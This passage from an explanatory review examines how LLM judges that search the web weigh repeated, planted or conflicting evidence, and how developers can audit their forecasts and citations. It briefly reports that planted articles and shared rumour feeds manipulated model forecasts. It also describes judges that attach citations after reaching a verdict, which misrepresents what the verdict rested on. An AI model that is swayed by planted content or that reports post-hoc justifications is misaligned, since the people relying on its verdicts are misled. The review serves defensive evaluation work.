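Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn the models' preference for official sources. When a social media claim appeared twice and a conflicting government claim appeared once, the models switched to the social media claim. Two copies from the same account shifted their preference by 30 points on average, nearly as much as copies from two different accounts (34 points). Naming both accounts above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points. This suggests that the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a model that reasons might be less affected by repetition.

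Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition in the same contest from 33 points to 7.

The way a system divides up text can change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting one source into four records increased its influence by 10 to 33 points, and merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts a long blog post into four passages may accidentally increase the post's influence.

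The right weight depends on how much the reports share. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated it for an artificial case in which each report is correct 65% of the time. If three reports from one source agree, they multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^{w}$$

where $w$ is the number of independent reports they are worth. Starting from a probability of 50%, the results are:

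| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Value of three agreeing reports, $w$ | Probability after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues told four recent models the exact correlation and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three copies as worth 2.9 reports, while GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the starting probability.

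A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. This improved Haiku's expected Brier score by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but worsened it by about the same amount when they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction faithfully, so they discarded good evidence when the reports were independent, and their expected Brier scores worsened by 0.044. The instruction is therefore a poor default for a strong model that already has information about how the reports are related.

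A searching judge rarely has that information, so it has to infer which pages share an origin. Liu and colleagues show that it can't always do this from text alone, though shared quotations, identical figures and agency credits are useful clues. A developer could group such pages before the judge reads them and keep any details that appear in only one version. AuditForecast does something similar at a later step, when it checks for circumstances with a common cause.

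Asking several models to vote doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of agents that shared a news feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the agents voted by majority or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

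### Planted pages

Some pages are written to influence their readers. *The Corroboration Illusion* found that planted articles moved forecasts substantially and that no single defence was sufficient. In ordinary use, restricting the search to the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive did not reduce accuracy. Qwen's Brier score was 0.248 with the restriction and 0.250 without it. But such a list protects the judge only if the search system verifies where each page came from instead of trusting its label.

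For the tenant's legal question, a short list of verified sites would probably be enough, because only a few official bodies publish the rules on withheld rent. The list would help much less with predicting how her landlord will react, because much of that evidence comes from tenants' forums and landlords' blogs, where anyone can post and many writers favor tenants or landlords.

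## Evidence that is found but ignored or misread

A genuine page about the right case helps only if the judge uses it and interprets it correctly. Badshah and colleagues found that nearly a third of their judge's mistakes in judging factual answers came from bad reasoning about accurate evidence.

In the separate-tickets example, the judge might find the 40-minute bag-drop deadline but ignore it and put the risk of a missed flight at 10%. It could also misread the airport's 60-minute minimum connection time, which is for single tickets, and apply it to a passenger with separate ones.

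### When the page contradicts what the model learned

Researchers usually study conflicts between what a model learned in training and what it reads by giving it a false statement and then asking about the same fact. For example, in *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 open models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer they had learned in training 24% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some of the facts.

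Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80), even with the same model and the same false statement. So a developer who measures how much a model relies on documents with one prompt can't assume the result holds for every prompt.

In these experiments the model's memory was right and the text was wrong, so it was better to rely on memory. A searching judge often faces the opposite case, in which its memory is out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models' answers least when the facts were disputed or changed over time. This is a problem for a judge of advice, which searches mainly for facts that change, such as rent rules and passport queues.

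Instructions can override this resistance. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models factual questions with a one-sentence false document. When instructed to use only the document, the models almost always repeated its false answer. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. Neither instruction suits an outcome judge, which has to trust a current timetable over its memory but shouldn't accept everything it reads. A more specific instruction might work better, such as one that gives official pages priority on rules, prices and dates.

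A judge's own answer can bias its verdict even when there is no page to contradict that answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for errors in factual answers without seeing the source. It wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and compare the given answer with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

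### A verdict given before reading

A judge that searches only when it is unsure has to give a verdict before it sees any evidence. Jeripity Venkata's experiments suggest that answering first may make a judge harder to correct. GPT-5.5 accepted the false document 98.4% of the time when it saw the document straight away, but 84.0% when it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. For the best-known third of the subjects, the rate after answering first was 71.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar drop, from 99.1% to 85.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

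The earlier answer may not explain all of this, because the prompt in the second test also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which the first test lacked. When a single prompt included a reminder of GPT-5.5's earlier answer but no warning, the model still accepted the document 98.2% of the time.

A developer can easily avoid the problem by asking for the second verdict in a new conversation that contains the evidence but not the first verdict. Ordinary code can then compare the two verdicts.

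### A passage in a long prompt

The right passage may be surrounded by thousands of words of other material. Fouilhé and colleagues tested a small version of this by inserting a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question. With about 100 words of filler, one small model, Pythia-2.8B, repeated the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The rate fell in other models, by as much as 28 percentage points among the Qwen3 models and 39 among the Ministral-3 models. Irrelevant text can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of a passage, and a developer can't tell which without testing the model.

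Kumar and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which a judge checked answers against the passages they came from. Adding 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by only 2 to 5 points. Long sources caused more trouble. When the judge checked summaries of long documents, access to the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.)

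Shorter extracts may help. In the same study, the judge found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest in meaning to each claim, compared with 93% when given the full source. These extracts made up 11% of the source, and the judge raised slightly more false alarms with them. But an extract, like a summary, can lose a condition such as "single tickets only", especially if the condition is in a heading. Keeping each sentence's heading and footnotes with it would be safer.

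### Forecasts that move too little

A judge can also take account of a page but change its prediction by too little. When a judge can estimate how strong a piece of evidence is, the likelihood ratio $LR$ shows how far the forecast should move:

$$\text{share of the warranted change}=\frac{\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{\log LR}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the forecasts before and after reading. The notice about holiday queues should multiply the odds of missing the flight by 1.3, raising the risk from 25% to 30%. A judge that raised it only to 27% would have made about 40% of the warranted change.

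*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model it tested updated its probabilities by less than Bayes' rule required, although larger models followed the rule more consistently. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount at first but too little later. A judge that reads many pages in sequence might give too little weight to the last ones.

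*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested forecasts on 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news item. Small models of up to 8 billion parameters made one forecast without the news and one with it. Yuan and colleagues compared each change with the change in Metaculus users' combined forecast over the same period. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the users' forecast, but by much less.

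The comparison probably exaggerates the fault. The users had followed events since the question opened, while the model read a single news item. Even a perfect forecaster with only that item might have changed its forecast less than the users did. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models also gave less extreme forecasts than prediction markets, even with news and market prices in the prompt. But that comparison covered only outcomes that happened, so any caution would look like a mistake.

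One likely reason models accept a false capital city but barely react to news is that the answer is explicit in the sentence about Poland, whereas the model has to work out how much a news item matters. The bag-drop deadline also has to be interpreted. There is no page on which the judge can read that the man will miss his flight, so it has to subtract 40 minutes from 75 and compare the result with a typical delay.

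### Forecast-Dojo: recording new evidence

The best recent measurements of how forecasts respond to accumulating news come from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*. They had 12 models forecast 230 public events from the prediction market Polymarket at several dates in each event's life. Each model worked under three conditions:

- It answered in a single call without tools.
- It could search 18.8 million dated news articles, open them and run calculations, but started afresh at each date.
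- It had the same tools and also kept a notebook of its forecast, evidence and open questions from one date to the next.

The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for every possible outcome and run from 0 to 2, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Event forecasts, Brier score from 0 to 2 | No tools | Tools | Tools and notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
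| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.696 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Tools improved the scores of all 12 models. Some of that gain may come from the calculations and the extra steps, since the version without tools had only one call. Ye and colleagues also kept only events that their archive covered well, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical question.

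When models had tools but no notebook, their average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last. Without tools, it stayed at about 0.77. The market's score improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438, so its lead over the models with tools grew from 0.07 to 0.17 as evidence accumulated. This growing lead is consistent with the models making poor use of later news, but traders may also have known things that weren't in the archive.

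Ye and colleagues tested whether forecasts improved when there was more new evidence. They counted the newly dated items of evidence in the models' notebooks, using only the items that *other* models had recorded so that a model's own note-taking couldn't affect the comparison. The average Brier score of models without a notebook improved by 0.007 when the least new evidence appeared between dates, and by 0.071 when the most appeared.

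They then calculated each model's *evidence capture*, which compares how much new evidence it recorded with how much the others did:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_t n_t A_t}{\sum_t A_t^2}$$

For each interval $t$ between forecast dates, $n_t$ is the average number of new items the model recorded and $A_t$ is the average for the other models. Suppose the other models averaged 2 new items in one interval and 4 in the next, while this model averaged 1 and 3. Its evidence capture is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4)/(2² + 4²) = 0.7, so it recorded new evidence at about 70% of the others' rate.

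Evidence capture ranged from 0.36 to 1.74. Models with higher values improved more between their first and last forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was weaker for the number of searches (0.31) and the number of articles opened (0.49). When Ye and colleagues matched answer labels less strictly, the correlation for evidence capture fell to 0.60.

This suggests that a developer should care more about what a judge gets from the pages it opens than about how many it opens. But there were only 12 models, and better models may keep better notes and make better forecasts without one causing the other. Evidence capture also measures only what a model wrote down, so a judge could copy the bag-drop deadline into its notebook and then ignore it when predicting.

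The notebook carries a model's previous forecast forward, so it also tests whether early verdicts hurt later forecasts. It improved the average score of six models and worsened that of the other six. In the last third of an event's life, the average score was 0.612 with the notebook and 0.606 without it. An earlier forecast evidently doesn't have to hurt later ones much, at least when the notebook also includes the evidence for it and the open questions.

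### Accurate predictions that agents don't use

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine image-reading models on games, navigation tasks and robot tasks. Before acting, a model could try the action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result, so the evidence available to it was reliable.

Average success nevertheless fell for six of the nine models and rose by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick tried actions in the copy on nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used the copy on only 21% of tasks. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

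The models misread some simulation results and got stuck in loops of planning and re-planning. They also tended to use the simulation to confirm a single guess, and Qian and colleagues observed that agents often discounted the result and grew more confident in their first idea. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the causes of these failures, so the exact share due to each is uncertain. The evidence here was a simulated future rather than a document, but Nguyen and colleagues' judges also gained little from screenshots of what actually happened.

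Qian and colleagues suggest that a model should simulate several possibilities and choose the one that best fits what it observes. A judge that searches could do something similar by first writing down what it would expect to find if 75 minutes were enough to make a flight connection, and what it would expect if they were not. A blog post by someone who caught a tight connection fits both possibilities, because some people get lucky even when the time is usually too short. The walking time from the gate to the bag drop is much more useful for telling them apart.

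### Three faults in a citation

A judge that links its statements to pages looks more trustworthy than one that doesn't. The links can be faulty in three ways, each of which needs a different check:

| Fault | Example from the flights | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't support the claim | The judge cites the ticket conditions for a bag-drop deadline of 20 minutes, but they give 40 | Read the cited sentence |
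| The page supports only a weaker claim | The judge cites the airport's 60-minute minimum for all passengers, but the page limits it to single tickets | Read the sentence with its conditions |
| The judge added the citation after reaching its verdict | The judge guesses that the risk is 10%, then attaches punctuality statistics that seem to fit | Change or remove the page and run the judge again |

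The fault in the second row is probably the most dangerous in advice. The link works and the number is on the page, so the man may well check them and be reassured.

A judge may make its prediction first and add a citation afterwards. Reading the cited page can't reveal this, because the page may still support the claim. This is more likely when developers ask for the prediction before the sources. Asking the judge to select passages before it predicts puts the steps in the right order, though it may still ignore the passages it selected.

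### What a judge catches when it can see the source

Developers often use another language model to check citations. Kumar and colleagues describe a case that shows why this judge needs to see the sources. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its passages didn't provide enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it identified one that gave a price of \$100 to \$300 per square foot.

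In one test, three judges assessed 1,100 factual claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, little better than chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge changed accuracy far less than supplying the document did.

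When given the document, the checker wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, and its balanced accuracy of 0.78 implies that it missed more than a quarter of the unsupported ones. At these rates, if 20 of 100 cited sentences in a judge's reports lacked support, the checker would catch about 14 of them, miss 6, and wrongly flag 12 of the 80 supported sentences. It can reduce the number of citations a person has to read, but it can't certify that a report is free of errors.

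When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before. Asking the judge to restate a long source before judging lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Summarising did help SAGE, which condensed a few short snippets rather than a long source.

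Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions they had written down in advance, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set. The benefit of showing the judge its source is much better established than their theory of why it helps.

### Changing a document to see whether the prediction moves

An audit can find evidence that a judge ignored or misapplied, even before anyone knows the outcome. It follows on from sorting errors by stage, but it also works on verdicts that nobody has yet found to be wrong. The developer needs the saved pages and the exact prompt:

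1. Run the judge about ten times on the unchanged pages, to see how much its forecast varies by chance.
2. Choose the page that should matter most and the page that the verdict relies on most. They may be different pages.
3. Write down how the forecast should respond to each planned change, before seeing any results.
4. Remove a page, reverse or alter its key fact, or swap it for a similar page about another case. Make one change at a time and leave everything else as it was.
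5. Run each version about ten times in new conversations and compare the averages.
6. Check every cited sentence in the original verdict against its source.

Suppose a judge has all the right pages about the man's flights but estimates the risk of a missed connection at 10%, which scores the advice at +60. Its stated reason is that the airport's minimum connection time is 60 minutes, so a 75-minute connection is comfortable. The results below are invented, and the middle column uses the earlier calculation, which put the risk at 30%.

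| Change to the pages | Risk a sound judge should give | Risk this judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| Remove the airport's connections page | About 30% | 21% |
| Raise the single-ticket minimum from 60 to 90 minutes | 30% or a little more | 46% |
| Extend the 60-minute minimum to separate tickets with bags to recheck | Well below 30% | 10% |
| Swap the page for one about another airport, also with a 60-minute minimum | About 30% | 10% |
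| Move the bag-drop deadline from 40 to 60 minutes before departure | Close to 100% | 11% |

The judge clearly relies on the connections page, even though the page doesn't apply to this passenger. Removing the page takes the estimated risk past the 20% break-even point and changes the score from +60 to −6. The judge also ignores the conditions attached to the page's 60-minute figure, since its prediction is the same whether or not the figure covers separate tickets or even belongs to the right airport.

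The last row shows that the judge also ignores the bag-drop deadline. With a 60-minute deadline, the man would have 15 minutes for a transfer that takes 25, so he would miss his next flight even if he landed on time. A judge that used the ticket conditions would almost certainly change its forecast from 11%.

Each of these changes has its limits:

- **Removing a page** may have no effect because another page contains the same fact, or because the model already knew it. The developer can remove every copy, but can't remove the model's memory. Irrelevant text of the same length should fill the gap, as in the control for searching.
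- **Altering a fact** may make the page implausible or put it in conflict with the others, in which case a good judge might be right to resist. And a judge that does respond may simply accept whatever it reads, like the models that placed Poland's capital in London.
- **Swapping a page** can produce a change that looks like an improvement. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the wrong source, the share of marked errors it found rose from 61% to 76%. But false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so the judge was just complaining more. Sound cases need to be in the test too.

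These tests show what the original forecast depended on, but not whether it was right. The developer still has to work out how much the evidence should have changed it. Subtraction is enough for the bag-drop deadline, but people could reasonably disagree about how much to change a forecast after a report that the landlord has ignored two other tenants. In that case, the audit can check little more than the direction of the change.

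### Checking the cited sentences

The last step of the audit is to compare each citation with its source. Suppose the judge's explanation cites a page for each of three statements. One is that the first flight lands more than 10 minutes late on 25% of Fridays, and the punctuality page supports this. Another is that the second airline will rebook the man if he arrives late, but under the ticket conditions this is guaranteed only when both flights are on one ticket. The third is that the minimum connection time is 60 minutes, but the airport's page gives that figure only for connections on a single ticket.

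A checker could easily pass the last statement, because the page gives a minimum of 60 minutes. The developer should first rewrite each claim to include the details of the case, such as "a passenger with a suitcase and separate tickets needs at least 60 minutes to connect", so that the missing support is much easier to see.

This check doesn't test whether the page is accurate, whether the judge left out a more important page, or whether a correct citation influenced the verdict. The punctuality statistics pass the check, but the judge may have added them after reaching its verdict. To find out, the developer could change the share of late Fridays from 25% to 60% and run the judge again. If the predicted risk stays at 10%, the statistics probably played no part in the prediction.
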